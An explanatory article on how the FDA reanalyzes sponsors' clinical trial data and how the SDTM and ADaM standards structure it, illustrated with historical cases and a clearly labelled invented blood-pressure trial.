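# Standardized study data formats: how the FDA reanalyzes drug companies' trials, and what AI testers would need to do the same

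## Why the FDA reruns drug companies' analyses

Standardized study data formats are fixed electronic layouts that drug companies use to send clinical trial records to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. A clinical trial typically gives one group of patients a drug and another group a placebo or an older treatment, then compares the outcomes. The company that wants to sell the drug runs the trial and calculates the result. The FDA then receives the patient-level data, which has separate rows for each participant, and its staff can recalculate the result. The formats became compulsory for studies starting after 2016, but the FDA was recalculating results decades earlier. AI developers also test their own products and publish the scores, so people who want to recheck those scores have reason to look at how the FDA does it.

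### Who produces the evidence

Regulators use the term "sponsor" for the company or body that runs a trial. The sponsor pays for the trial and writes the protocol, the plan that sets which patients may enter and what the trial will measure. It recruits hospital and clinic doctors, known as investigators, to treat the patients. The investigators record each patient's data on a case report form (CRF) and send it to the sponsor, whose statisticians analyze the data. A sponsor can hand any of this work to a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for hire.

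The FDA has no trials of its own to compare with the company's. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, companies must test their drugs and send in the evidence, and the agency's drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself". An archived FDA page, *Development Resources*, traces this to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which doesn't make the agency responsible for developing drugs, so it reviews what developers submit. The company also bears the burden of proof. According to Navarro's FDA slides, *Evidence of Clinical Effectiveness and Data Requirements For an NDA*, the applicant must supply full reports of its investigations, and since 1962 no new drug can go on sale without the agency's positive approval. An advantage of this arrangement is that the company hoping to profit from a drug pays to find out whether it works.

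The drawback is that the same firm decides which patients to leave out, how to classify a doubtful outcome and which analysis to put first, and it gains if those decisions favor the drug. They can make the result wrong even when all the data are real. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, warned that even systematic reviews of the published trials can be distorted when sponsors have strong reasons to suppress or promote selected data. Approvals also rest on fewer studies than they used to. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number per approval was one, while industry's share of the sponsorship grew. When a drug has only one trial behind it, there is no other trial that might expose a mistake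 in the analysis.

### What the company sends

Sponsors file four main types of application with the FDA. The first is an investigational new drug application (IND). Federal law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, and FDA's *Types of Applications* explains that the IND exempts the sponsor from this rule so that it can supply its investigators. After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. For most drugs it files a new drug application (NDA), which should tell "the drug's whole story", according to FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. Schniepp (2021), in *The Facts About Filing Drug Applications*, gives the biologics license application (BLA) as the other route to market for a new drug; it covers products such as vaccines and antibodies. Makers of generic copies file an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA), which relies on the original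 drug's trials and mainly has to show that the copy is equivalent. Reanalysis, which means recomputing a result from the underlying records, matters most for NDAs and BLAs because they include the trials that test whether a drug works.

The federal rule on what an NDA must contain, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires a summary about as detailed as a medical journal article, along with five or six technical sections, drug samples and the proposed label. An application differs from a journal article mainly in the patient data that comes with the summary. The company must submit tabulations of "the data on each patient in each study", except data the agency agrees in advance it does not need. It must also submit the complete case report form for every patient who died or who dropped out because of an adverse event, including patients on placebo.

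The FDA settled the argument behind that requirement in its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985). Until then, companies had to submit every case report form. Each form ran from 5 to 50 pages and an application often covered 1,000 to 3,000 patients, so the forms could total 5,000 to 150,000 pages. The FDA proposed accepting tabulations instead for most patients. Some commenters wanted it to keep requiring every form. Others thought summaries alone would be enough, and several objected to submitting "every datum" just so FDA reviewers could redo analyses the company had already done. They preferred figures for groups of patients, like those in journals.

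The FDA replied that a summary always reflects its writer's judgment about which data are important, so an independent review needs the underlying records. But it agreed to require less material, letting companies leave out tabulations of effectiveness from uncontrolled studies, and it expected to request about 75 percent fewer forms.

### Four kinds of checking

A regulator reviewing a drug application can read the company's report and question it, rerun the company's analysis to see whether the same numbers come out, reanalyze the data under different assumptions, and send inspectors to the hospitals where investigators recorded the data. Each of these checks catches different errors, though people often describe them all as "checking the results".

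When Sweden's Medical Products Agency assessed the flu drug Relenza for Europe in the late 1990s, it worked from summaries that the manufacturer had compiled. The agency did not generally reanalyze data, and it normally had no statistician in the primary review. Mulinari and Davis (2017) compared its files with the FDA's in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*. The Swedish assessor asked the company 42 questions and saw that the North American trial, the largest of the three main ones, had essentially failed. But when the company offered an explanation, she had no calculation of her own to check it against, and she accepted it.

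Reproducing a drug company's numbers requires the trial data, and it can reveal errors and omissions. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), an FDA manager said that agency statisticians repeat the sponsor's analyses and treat any disagreement as a sign of possible data errors. In one case, the submission lacked the results of certain analyses that the protocol called for. FDA staff ran them and got a statistically significant result that counted against the product. They also found that the summary statistics in a key table did not all come from the same analysis. "Validation of applicants' analyses" is still among the duties listed in the FDA's *Office of Biostatistics*.

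FDA reviewers may go beyond the company's planned analyses and reanalyze a trial under different assumptions. This is ordinary work, according to the FDA's archived handbook for the review process. Its page *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?* says that much of the primary review consists of attempts to confirm the company's conclusion, and that a review is likely to involve redoing or extending the company's analyses. For example, a medical reviewer may want to know how well the drug works in a group of patients whom the company never analyzed separately. Or the reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients are "evaluable" (fit to count in the analysis) and test the drug's effectiveness again on a different population. If the result differs from the company's, the medical reviewer is likely to ask a statistician for a further reanalysis. The page still mentions "approvable" letters,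 a category that the FDA dropped in 2008, so the practice predates the compulsory data formats by at least eight years.

The FDA's review of Relenza shows what reanalyzing the data adds to reading a company's report. In patients with confirmed influenza, the North American trial found that the drug shortened symptoms by one day, with a p-value of 0.078. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing, and regulators usually want it below 0.05.) The company argued that this was close enough to the threshold to count as a less strongly positive result. Michael Elashoff, the FDA's statistical reviewer, tried other tests and other outcome measures, and the trend disappeared in most of them. He also found that the drug's effect varied between the trials by more than chance would explain, and noted that the North American patients had taken almost twice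 as much relief medication as the European ones. The FDA therefore refused to pool the trials, whereas the European label has carried a pooled figure of 1.5 days since 2001.

Both agencies approved the drug, the FDA against a 13–4 vote of its own advisory committee, so the difference was in what the labels claimed. The Swedish agency also seems to have been more lenient with evidence that both had seen. Mulinari and Davis nevertheless attribute most of the divergence to method, and the detail of Elashoff's objections makes that plausible. The FDA's reanalysis had a larger effect in a more recent case. Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, reports that the FDA's review of the cancer drug olaparib pointed to possibly worse outcomes among prostate cancer patients without a BRCA gene variant. Readers could not have found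 this in the published article. The FDA restricted the approval to patients who have the variant, which closely matches the handbook's subgroup example.

None of this helps if the records are false, so FDA inspectors compare the company's data with the hospital's original files. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA's drug center inspected about 350 investigators a year in the late 1990s, and a domestic inspection took 70 hours on average and cost $7,350. After one cancer drug had been approved for a further use, regulators learned that one of the trial's 157 major sites had falsified data. The FDA audited 41 sites and recalculated the result without any site that had shown a discrepancy, and the drug still did significantly better. This reanalysis was possible only because the FDA could tell which patients belonged to which site.

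### From form to table

A patient's data passes through four records on the way to a published figure. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 152 at the start of a trial and 138 after eight weeks. The investigator writes both readings on the case report form. The sponsor copies them into a tabulation dataset, which must now follow the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), with a separate row for each reading. The sponsor's programmers use those rows to derive an analysis dataset, now laid out under the Analysis Data Model (ADaM). It contains the patient's change of −14 and a marker showing whether the patient counts in the main analysis. The last record is a table in the report, which shows only the average change across several hundred people.

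The hospital's own charts, x-rays and laboratory results come before all four. They stay at the hospital, where only an inspector sees them. Copying a reading from a form to a row takes little judgment, but setting the marker in the analysis dataset can take a lot, because someone has to decide who counts.

The result of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial depended on that decision. In the late 1970s, Ciba-Geigy tested Anturane, an existing drug that affects blood platelets, in more than 1,500 people who had had a heart attack about a month earlier. Robert Temple, who reviewed the deaths for the FDA, later went through the figures in a talk (Temple, 2018, in *Data Quality*). The reported totals left out nine patients who had been removed from the trial after they died, some because they had not taken their medicine and others because they should never have entered the trial.

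| Cardiac deaths | Placebo | Anturane |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 62 | 43 |
| Removed after death for not taking the medicine | 1 | 2 |
| Removed after death as ineligible | 0 | 6 |
| With the removed patients restored | 63 | 51 |

The reported difference had a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding the nine patients back raised it above 0.2. A reader who has only the figure 43 cannot make this correction, because the figure is the same whether the company dropped eight patients or none. To undo the exclusions, a reviewer needs a row for every patient who entered the trial, with the treatment, any date of death, and the date of and reason for any removal.

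The dataset alone could not verify the trial's most striking claim, that 6 patients on Anturane died suddenly in the first six months, compared with 24 on placebo. In a dataset, "sudden death" is only a label someone has assigned, so Temple had to read how each patient died to check it. The company's first submission contained typed copies of the case report forms and none of the special forms describing the final illness, and an FDA colleague, John Harter, had to demand the originals. Of two patients who died within four weeks of a second heart attack, the one on placebo was classified as a sudden death and the one on Anturane as a heart attack. By the time Temple had reviewed about half of all the deaths, the count was 18 sudden deaths on placebo and 11 on Anturane, and the FDA abandoned the classification as unreliable. Temple acknowledges that one person did the review, knowing which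 treatment each patient had received, so the new count is rough, but it was enough to show that the original count was unreliable. In April 1980 the FDA turned the drug down, five months after its advisory committee had recommended approval.

The FDA had the legal right to patient-level data and reviewers who expected to use it, but reanalysis was slow. According to the Institute of Medicine, clinical and statistical reviewers often spent half or more of their time on an application assessing whether the data were valid. The 1985 regulations specified what the tabulations had to contain, but left their layout for the company and the agency to discuss, and allowed the archival copy of an application to be on microfiche. Reviewers had to type figures from microfiche into a computer before they could calculate anything from them. By 1988 the FDA's guideline on the clinical and statistical parts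 of an application had a heading for the format of data requested from the sponsor, so the agency knew that format was part of the problem.

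## How SDTM arranges the collected data

The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC) is a non-profit that writes data standards for medical research. Its *Study Data Tabulation Model* (2004) was the first release of SDTM, the layout that drug companies now use for collected trial data. The model defines the kinds of tables and columns, and a separate implementation guide explains how to use them for human trials. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) adds the agency's own advice, which sometimes differs from CDISC's.

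A small trial makes the layout easier to follow. The trial below is invented, and so are its patients. Six people with high blood pressure take either a drug or a placebo for eight weeks, and investigators measure their systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading). On a spreadsheet, the results might look like this:

| Patient (invented) | Treatment | Baseline | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
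| 001 | Drug | 150 | 138 |
| 002 | Drug | 160 | 141 |
| 003 | Drug | 148 | no visit |
| 004 | Placebo | 152 | 149 |
| 005 | Placebo | 158 | 156 |
| 006 | Placebo | 149 | 150 |

Patient 003 also had a reading of 144 at week 4, before missing the week 8 visit. (The example ignores the other patients' week 4 readings.)

Anyone can read this spreadsheet, but a program can't use it until someone has programmed in what the headings mean. Another company might write "Wk 8", give each visit its own sheet, or keep the treatments in a separate file. A reviewer running the same analysis on both companies' trials would first have to rearrange one company's data. SDTM avoids this by specifying the arrangement in advance.

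### Domains and classes

SDTM divides a trial's records into datasets called domains. Each domain covers one topic, such as side effects, and has a two-letter code. Most domains belong to one of three observation classes. Interventions are treatments that patients receive and other substances they take. The definition reproduced by World Of Taxonomy, a website that collects classification systems, covers the trial drug, other medicines, surgery, alcohol, tobacco and caffeine. Events are things that happen to patients outside the planned tests, such as a side effect or a decision to leave the trial. Findings are the results of tests, measurements and questionnaires.

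| Domain | Class | What a row holds |
|---|---|---|
| DM, demographics | Special purpose | One patient, with age, sex and treatment group |
| EX, exposure | Interventions | A dose, or a period on the same dose, of the trial treatment |
| AE, adverse events | Events | One side effect or other medical problem |
| LB, laboratory | Findings | One result of one laboratory test |
| VS, vital signs | Findings | One measurement, such as a blood pressure or weight |

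Domains in the same class take their columns from the same set, so someone who knows one findings domain can understand the layout of the others. For example, the original result is in a column called VSORRES in vital signs and LBORRES in laboratory data. CDISC writes the general name as --ORRES, where the two hyphens stand for the domain code. An early version of the implementation guide, 3.1.1, had 25 domains with 495 columns between them, according to *CDISC SDTM*, documentation from the statistical software company SAS.

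Each column, or variable, also has a role. Identifiers give the study, the patient and the record number. The topic variable names what the row is about, which is the test in a findings domain, the treatment in an interventions domain and the reported problem in an events domain. Qualifiers add details such as a result, a unit or a severity. Timing variables record when the test, treatment or problem occurred.

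### A row for each measurement

In the vital signs domain, the invented trial's readings go down the page instead of across it. These are some of the rows, with a body weight added for patient 001:

| USUBJID | VSSEQ | VSTESTCD | VSORRES | VSORRESU | VSSTRESC | VSSTRESN | VSSTRESU | VISIT | VSDTC | VSDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-001 | 1 | SYSBP | 150 | mmHg | 150 | 150 | mmHg | BASELINE | 2025-04-07 | 1 |
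| BP01-001 | 3 | SYSBP | 138 | mmHg | 138 | 138 | mmHg | WEEK 8 | 2025-06-02 | 57 |
| BP01-001 | 4 | WEIGHT | 176 | LB | 79.8 | 79.8 | kg | BASELINE | 2025-04-07 | 1 |
| BP01-003 | 1 | SYSBP | 148 | mmHg | 148 | 148 | mmHg | BASELINE | 2025-04-14 | 1 |
| BP01-003 | 2 | SYSBP | 144 | mmHg | 144 | 144 | mmHg | WEEK 4 | 2025-05-12 | 29 |

USUBJID identifies the patient, and VSSEQ gives each of that patient's rows a number. VSTESTCD is the topic variable. The five columns after it are qualifiers, and the last three are timing variables. An extra visit or test adds rows but no columns, so a program that reads the dataset doesn't have to change.

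The result appears in three columns. VSORRES holds it as the investigator recorded it, VSSTRESC holds it as text in the trial's standard unit, and VSSTRESN holds the standardized result as a number. The three values are the same for blood pressure but differ for patient 001's weight, which the clinic recorded in pounds and the sponsor converted to kilograms. The standardized result has a text column because some results aren't numbers. If a laboratory reports "NEGATIVE" or "<0.2", the numeric column stays empty. A reviewer can check the conversion by comparing the original and standardized values.

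SDTM's standard columns do not determine which units to use. The FDA asks for laboratory results twice, once in international units in the LB domain and once in the conventional units familiar to American doctors, in an extra domain called LC. A glucose level of 5.0 mmol/L in LB would appear as 90 mg/dL in LC. The agency says the laboratory itself should ideally supply both.

Dates follow ISO 8601, an international standard that puts the year first. An American reads 04/07/2025 as April 7 and most Europeans read it as July 4, but 2025-04-07 is unambiguous. If a patient remembers only the month in which an illness began, the sponsor can enter 2025-04 without inventing a day. VSDY gives the study day, counted from the patient's start date, so a reviewer can line up patients who joined at different times. Day 1 is the start date, the day before is day −1, and there is no day 0.

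Patient 003 has no row for week 8. The gap could mean that the patient stayed away, that nobody took a reading, or that someone deleted the reading. The FDA therefore prefers sponsors to list every scheduled visit in the subject visits domain (SV), whether or not it took place, and to give the reason for any missed visit. Sponsors also send trial design datasets, which describe the planned treatment groups, the periods each patient should pass through, the planned visits and the entry criteria. One of these, the trial summary (TS), lists facts about the whole study, such as the planned age range and the data cutoff date. A program can compare the plan with the visit records and list everyone who should have had a week 8 reading but didn't.

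Another domain, DV, records departures from the protocol, such as a patient taking a forbidden medicine. The FDA looks for patterns in these departures across hospitals when it decides which hospitals to inspect.

### Matching readings to patients

None of the vital signs rows shows which treatment the patient received. SDTM keeps that in the demographics domain, which has a single row for each patient:

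| USUBJID | SUBJID | RFSTDTC | AGE | SEX | ARM | ACTARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-001 | 001 | 2025-04-07 | 58 | F | Drug | Drug |
| BP01-002 | 002 | 2025-04-08 | 64 | M | Drug | Drug |
| BP01-003 | 003 | 2025-04-14 | 49 | M | Drug | Drug |
| BP01-004 | 004 | 2025-04-09 | 61 | F | Placebo | Placebo |
| BP01-005 | 005 | 2025-04-15 | 55 | M | Placebo | Placebo |
| BP01-006 | 006 | 2025-04-16 | 67 | F | Placebo | Placebo |

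RFSTDTC is the date from which study days are counted. ARM is the group the trial assigned the patient to, and ACTARM is the treatment the patient actually got. If a patient was assigned to the drug group but never took a dose, ACTARM would be blank. The FDA also wants ARM and ACTARM left blank for people who failed screening and never entered the trial. This departs from CDISC's guide, because, the FDA says, "Screen Failure" would otherwise appear in the data as though it were a treatment.

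To compare the two groups, a program has to look up each reading's unique subject identifier (USUBJID) in the demographics domain. A patient's USUBJID must be the same in every dataset and every study of the product. If patient 001 joins a follow-up study, the patient may get a new SUBJID but must keep the same USUBJID so that a reviewer can follow them from one study to the next.

The lookup works only if the identifiers match character for character. If one vital signs row has BP01-0001 instead of BP01-001, a person would guess that this is the same patient, but a program would find no match in the demographics domain, and the reading would have no treatment group. A space at the end can have the same effect and is harder to see. The FDA has received applications in which the identifiers looked the same across datasets but some had extra zeros. It describes mistakes with USUBJID as common,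 and they often force sponsors to resubmit their data.

### Agreed names and terms

The Conformance Guide explains the need for standard names with an example from hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that consists of red cells. The number 44 means nothing without metadata, in this case the name of the test and the unit. If three datasets contain "Hematocrit = 44", "Hct = 44" and "Hct Lab Test = 44", a doctor would recognize the same test, but a program would treat them as three different tests, even if the units also matched. The definition of each name has to stay constant too, so that a hematocrit result has the same meaning in every study.

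Related values also need to be linked correctly. The Guide gives two blood pressures, one taken lying down and one standing three minutes later, and says that a fall of 20 on standing is a sign of a medical condition. A reader can see the fall only by knowing which posture goes with which reading. The Guide reverses its own figures, giving 90 for lying down and 110 for standing, which is a rise. A reader can catch this mistake because each number is labelled with a posture.

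The FDA aims for semantic interoperability, meaning that the receiving program can interpret the data as well as open the file. With only technical interoperability, the file arrives intact but a person may have to work out what it means. Process interoperability, a more ambitious level, would deliver the right data automatically at each step of someone's work. The FDA considers this level relatively unimportant for study data, since nearly all of the data arrives after the trial has finished.

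Sponsors reach the semantic level mainly through controlled terminology, fixed lists of permitted terms that an outside body maintains. CDISC's lists, hosted by the National Cancer Institute, supply codes such as SYSBP for systolic pressure. Other organizations' dictionaries cover medicines and side effects. For side effects, the FDA expects sponsors to use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which arranges terms in a hierarchy from specific problems to broad groups of disorders. If one investigator writes "bad headache" and another writes "head pain", the sponsor can code both as "Headache", which falls under nervous system disorders. The investigators' words stay in one column and the coded term goes in another, so a reviewer can count headaches or all nervous system problems across hospitals and check whether the coding was fair.

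The terms must match the dictionary exactly, including capital letters and hyphens. The FDA reports that sponsors frequently get these details wrong, which makes it harder to use automated tools. If a program counts two spellings of the same side effect separately, the side effect will look rarer than it is. Dictionary versions also cause problems, because an application may include studies that started years apart and used different editions of MedDRA. The FDA doesn't require sponsors to recode the older studies, but they must use a single edition when they pool studies for an overall safety summary.

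Even a careful sponsor can have trouble following the lists. Quick (2025), in *A Little Bit of This and That*, pointed out that one entry in the trial summary was "FDA Tech Spec" in the FDA's Guide but "FDA Technical Specification" in CDISC's list. Quick advised using CDISC's wording to avoid problems in a conformance check. The Guide's December 2025 edition still has the short form.

### Data that do not fit

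Trials often collect something for which SDTM has no column. Suppose the invented trial's form asked whether the patient had drunk coffee in the hour before each reading. The standard doesn't allow the sponsor to add a coffee column to the vital signs domain, so each answer goes in its own row of a supplemental qualifiers dataset, known as SUPPQUAL. The row gives the patient, the number of the vital signs row the answer belongs to, a short name for the extra variable, a label and the answer.

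SUPPQUAL lets a sponsor submit almost anything, but it makes more work for whoever uses the data. Before analyzing the coffee answers, a reviewer has to turn the rows back into a column and attach it to the right readings. SUPPQUAL also stores every value as text, so the reviewer has to convert any numbers. The FDA advises sponsors to use it only for key data that fit nowhere else, and generally not to use it for variables that support the main analyses.

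If no standard domain fits a category of data, the sponsor can create a custom domain, normally modeled on one of the three observation classes. Some custom domains become semi-official. For example, CDISC's guidance on studies of the heart's electrical rhythm has recommended a custom domain called QT since 2014, but according to Quick, QT had still not entered the main standard by 2025.

CDISC also publishes guides for particular diseases, and the FDA has found gaps in several, so a sponsor could follow a guide and still leave out something a reviewer needs. In data from earlier prostate cancer trials, about 10 percent of scans couldn't be read for bone lesions, but the prostate cancer guide has no flag for unreadable scans. The FDA calls it an oversight that the colorectal cancer guide doesn't address the importance of recording patients' earlier treatments.

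### Choices the sponsor still makes

Two competent teams can turn the same forms into different SDTM datasets, partly because CDISC lets sponsors include or exclude some columns. SAS warns its customers that any implementation of a CDISC standard "requires interpretation of that standard". CDISC labels variables as required, expected or permissible. The FDA asks sponsors to submit variables of all three kinds if they were collected in the trial or used in a calculation, but a sponsor might take "permissible" to mean optional. Sponsors frequently mark a side effect as serious but omit the reason, such as a hospital stay, even when the investigator wrote it on the form.

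Some choices about how to arrange the data change the number of events counted. A headache that starts mild and becomes severe may produce two records on the form, and CDISC's guide lets the sponsor merge them into one. PHUSE's *SDTM/ADaM IG Nuances*, a set of answers from an association of people who work with clinical trial data, advises sponsors to explain how they chose the merged record's severity, likely cause and outcome. It also says that a merged record sometimes can't be traced back to the originals. A reviewer would then see one severe headache and couldn't tell which day it got worse.

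SDTM uses one demographics row per patient, which makes it hard to record people who enter the same trial twice. The FDA told sponsors to put the main enrollment in that row and the others in a custom domain with a similar structure. But demographics is a special-purpose domain, and Quick notes that CDISC's rules don't allow custom domains of that type, so sponsors had to decide for themselves how to build and label the new one. Side effects were even harder to record. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, describes how those from both enrollment periods ended up under the same identifier, with only supplementary fields to separate them.

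The most important gap concerns adjudicated outcomes. In many trials, a committee of doctors decides whether an event such as a heart attack meets the trial's definition. The main result may depend on these decisions, as it did on the classification of sudden deaths in the Anturane trial. In December 2025 the FDA still said adjudication data had no standard or established best practice. It advises sponsors to agree on an approach with the reviewing division, explain it in a document for reviewers, and clearly mark the committee's decisions to distinguish them from the data as first collected.

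CDISC has drafted a solution, a new event adjudication domain called EA, in which each adjudicator's judgments get their own rows (Kelly 2026, *SDTMIG v4.0*). In Kelly's example, two adjudicators examine a suspected acute coronary syndrome and record whether it happened, what type it was and when it began. A flag marks the rows that the committee accepted. The sponsor must not change the original side effect or laboratory records to match the verdict. A reviewer could use this dataset to recalculate the result without the events on which the adjudicators disagreed. The reviewer would still need the patient's case records to judge whether a verdict was right.

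### Which version applies

The FDA's Data Standards Catalog lists the versions of data standards that the agency supports or requires. Federal Register's *Data Standards; Support and Requirement Begins for the Clinical Data Interchange Standards* (2023) announced the move to SDTM 2.0 and version 3.4 of its implementation guide. The FDA began supporting both on December 13, 2023, and began requiring them on March 15, 2025, for NDAs, ANDAs, and certain BLAs and INDs. It stopped requiring version 3.2 of the guide on the day it began supporting 3.4.

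The event adjudication domain is part of the next versions, SDTM 3.0 and implementation guide 4.0. CDISC released drafts for public comment in February 2026, and Cytel expected the final versions later that year (*SDTM IG 4.0 and SDTM 3.0*, 2026). The new versions also include a standard domain for people who enroll more than once, and they replace SUPPQUAL with datasets that give each extra variable its own column. The coffee answers in the invented trial would still be in a separate file, but they would have their own column, which a reviewer could attach directly to the readings.

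The FDA examined both documents in 2025 while CDISC was still developing them, according to FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). The FDA has to give at least a year's notice before it requires a new version of a standard, as FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER* explains, so no sponsor will have to use SDTM 3.0 before 2027. The wait may well be longer, since the FDA didn't require guide 3.4 until more than three years after CDISC released it. The agency can change its own advice much faster. It updated the Conformance Guide twice in 2025 and again in June 2026 (FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide*, 2026).

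## How ADaM prepares the data for analysis

SDTM datasets hold what the investigators collected, but a statistical test usually needs more. In the invented blood pressure trial, the vital signs rows contain patient 001's readings of 150 and 138 but not the fall of 12, and the patient's treatment is in a different dataset. Someone also has to decide which reading counts as the starting point, which patients belong in the comparison, and what to do about patient 003, who missed the last visit. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) is CDISC's layout for a second set of datasets, in which the sponsor has already done this work. According to SAS's *CDISC ADaM 2.1*, SDTM is optimized for tabulating data and ADaM for deriving and analyzing it.

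An FDA reviewer could in principle derive everything from SDTM, but would have to guess some of the sponsor's rules. If the reviewer's answer then differed from the sponsor's, it would be hard to tell whether the sponsor had made a mistake or the reviewer had guessed wrong. With both SDTM and ADaM, the reviewer can check the derivations against the collected data and rerun the test as a separate step.

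### One row per patient

Every trial submitted in ADaM format should have a subject-level dataset, ADSL, with one row for each patient. For the invented trial it might look like this:

| USUBJID | TRT01P | AGE | SEX | ITTFL | SAFFL | PPROTFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-001 | Drug | 58 | F | Y | Y | Y |
| BP01-002 | Drug | 64 | M | Y | Y | Y |
| BP01-003 | Drug | 49 | M | Y | Y | N |
| BP01-004 | Placebo | 61 | F | Y | Y | Y |
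| BP01-005 | Placebo | 55 | M | Y | Y | Y |
| BP01-006 | Placebo | 67 | F | Y | Y | Y |

TRT01P is the planned treatment. The last three columns are population flags, which show the groups each patient belongs to for analysis. ITTFL marks the intent-to-treat population, normally everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they took it. SAFFL marks the safety population, normally everyone who took at least one dose. PPROTFL marks the per-protocol population, the patients who followed the protocol closely enough. The invented protocol requires a week 8 visit for this group, so patient 003 has an N in that column.

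*A Guide to the ADaM Basic Data Structure for Dataset Designers* (Barrick and Troxell, 2014) explains that subject-level flags must be Y or N and never blank. In the Anturane trial, a row with an N for each of the nine removed patients would have let a reviewer find them in seconds. The flag doesn't record why a patient was excluded, so the reviewer has to look for the reason in the protocol departures in SDTM or in the sponsor's documentation.

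ADSL also holds characteristics that might affect the outcome. The FDA asks sponsors to include the important ones from the protocol, such as disease severity scores or lung function at the start of the trial. In vaccine studies, these might include earlier infections and vaccinations.

Sponsors then copy the ADSL columns an analysis needs, such as treatment, sex, age, hospital and population flags, into the other ADaM datasets. Although SDTM doesn't allow this repetition, ADaM encourages it so that a reviewer can compare men with women without first joining two files.

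### From readings to changes

ADaM's main layout for measurements is the basic data structure. It normally has one row for each patient, measurement and time point, though a patient can have extra rows. Here is part of the invented trial's vital signs analysis dataset, ADVS, leaving out most of the baseline rows:

| USUBJID | TRTP | PARAMCD | AVISIT | AVAL | BASE | CHG | ABLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
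| BP01-001 | Drug | SYSBP | BASELINE | 150 | 150 | | Y |
| BP01-001 | Drug | SYSBP | WEEK 8 | 138 | 150 | −12 | |
| BP01-002 | Drug | SYSBP | WEEK 8 | 141 | 160 | −19 | |
| BP01-003 | Drug | SYSBP | WEEK 4 | 144 | 148 | −4 | |
| BP01-004 | Placebo | SYSBP | WEEK 8 | 149 | 152 | −3 | |
| BP01-005 | Placebo | SYSBP | WEEK 8 | 156 | 158 | −2 | |
| BP01-006 | Placebo | SYSBP | WEEK 8 | 150 | 149 | 1 | |

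PARAMCD is a short code for the parameter, the thing measured, and a longer column called PARAM describes it in full. AVAL is the value for analysis. BASE is the patient's baseline value, repeated on each row, and ABLFL marks the row it came from. CHG is the change from baseline:

CHG = AVAL − BASE

For patient 001, this is 138 − 150 = −12.

PARAM has to describe the value completely. In SDTM, other columns, such as the patient's position, qualify the test name. Barrick and Troxell point out that ADaM doesn't allow such qualifiers. If the invented trial had measured patients' blood pressure both lying down and standing, SDTM could use SYSBP for both and put the position in its own column, but ADaM would need two parameters. PARAM also has to include the unit. As with SDTM, the FDA wants laboratory results in both sets of units, here in datasets called ADLB and ADLC. It wants all the tests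 in them, including unscheduled ones and those from local laboratories.

With the changes in a column, the trial's first result takes little arithmetic. Using only patients seen at week 8, the mean change on the drug is (−12 − 19) ÷ 2 = −15.5. On placebo it is (−3 − 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = −1.33. The drug group's pressure therefore fell by 14.2 mmHg more than the placebo group's. (Two patients against three would prove nothing in a real trial.)

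In SAS, the software that many drug company statisticians use, a ready-made command is called a procedure, or "proc". One procedure is enough to get both means:

```
proc means data=advs mean;
  where ITTFL="Y" and PARAMCD="SYSBP" and AVISIT="WEEK 8"
    and DTYPE="" and ANL01FL="Y";
  class TRTP;
  var CHG;
run;
```

The "where" lines select the rows, the "class" line splits them by treatment, and the "var" line names the column to average. To get a p-value, the statistician would use a different procedure and could keep the same "where" lines.

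ANL01FL, which is in the full dataset but not in the extract above, marks which reading to use when a patient has more than one for the same visit. Suppose a patient has two readings that could both count as week 8, one on day 50 and one on day 61. If the sponsor's rule is to use the reading closest to the planned day, and the planned day is 57, the day 61 reading gets the flag and the day 50 reading stays in the dataset without it. A patient's only eligible reading also needs the flag, or selecting by the flag will miss that patient.

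Under CDISC's model, a statistician should be able to analyze an ADaM dataset "with minimal programming", without first turning rows into columns or making other complex changes. People in the industry describe such a dataset as "one proc away" from the result, meaning one SAS procedure. Minjoe and Widel, who have both worked on the standard for more than 15 years, think this takes the aim too literally (*ADaM Fundamental Principles vs. Rules*, 2025). Some tables still need several procedures.

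### Filling in the missing reading

Patient 003 has no week 8 reading, so the calculation above leaves that patient out. Another approach is to assume that the last known pressure stayed the same, a method called last observation carried forward, or LOCF. ADaM handles this by adding a row:

| USUBJID | AVISIT | ADT | AVAL | BASE | CHG | DTYPE | VSSEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-003 | WEEK 4 | 2025-05-12 | 144 | 148 | −4 | | 2 |
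| BP01-003 | WEEK 8 | 2025-05-12 | 144 | 148 | −4 | LOCF | 2 |

DTYPE (derivation type) is blank for the real reading and contains "LOCF" in the added row. As in Barrick and Troxell's example, the added row also keeps the date and SDTM record number of the reading it came from, so anyone can see that the "week 8" value dates from May 12, four weeks after the patient started.

One dataset can therefore serve both analyses. Selecting DTYPE="" keeps only real readings, while selecting (DTYPE="" or DTYPE="LOCF") adds patient 003, whose small fall would reduce the drug's apparent effect. Without the DTYPE column, a reviewer would see three ordinary week 8 readings on the drug and have no reason to question the one carried forward.

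DTYPE can mark other calculated rows, such as an average of several readings or a patient's highest value after treatment began. NCI's *ADaM Terminology* (2019) lets sponsors add methods to its list of derivation types. A method's name may not be enough to repeat the calculation, and the FDA expects the accompanying documentation to explain every imputation method.

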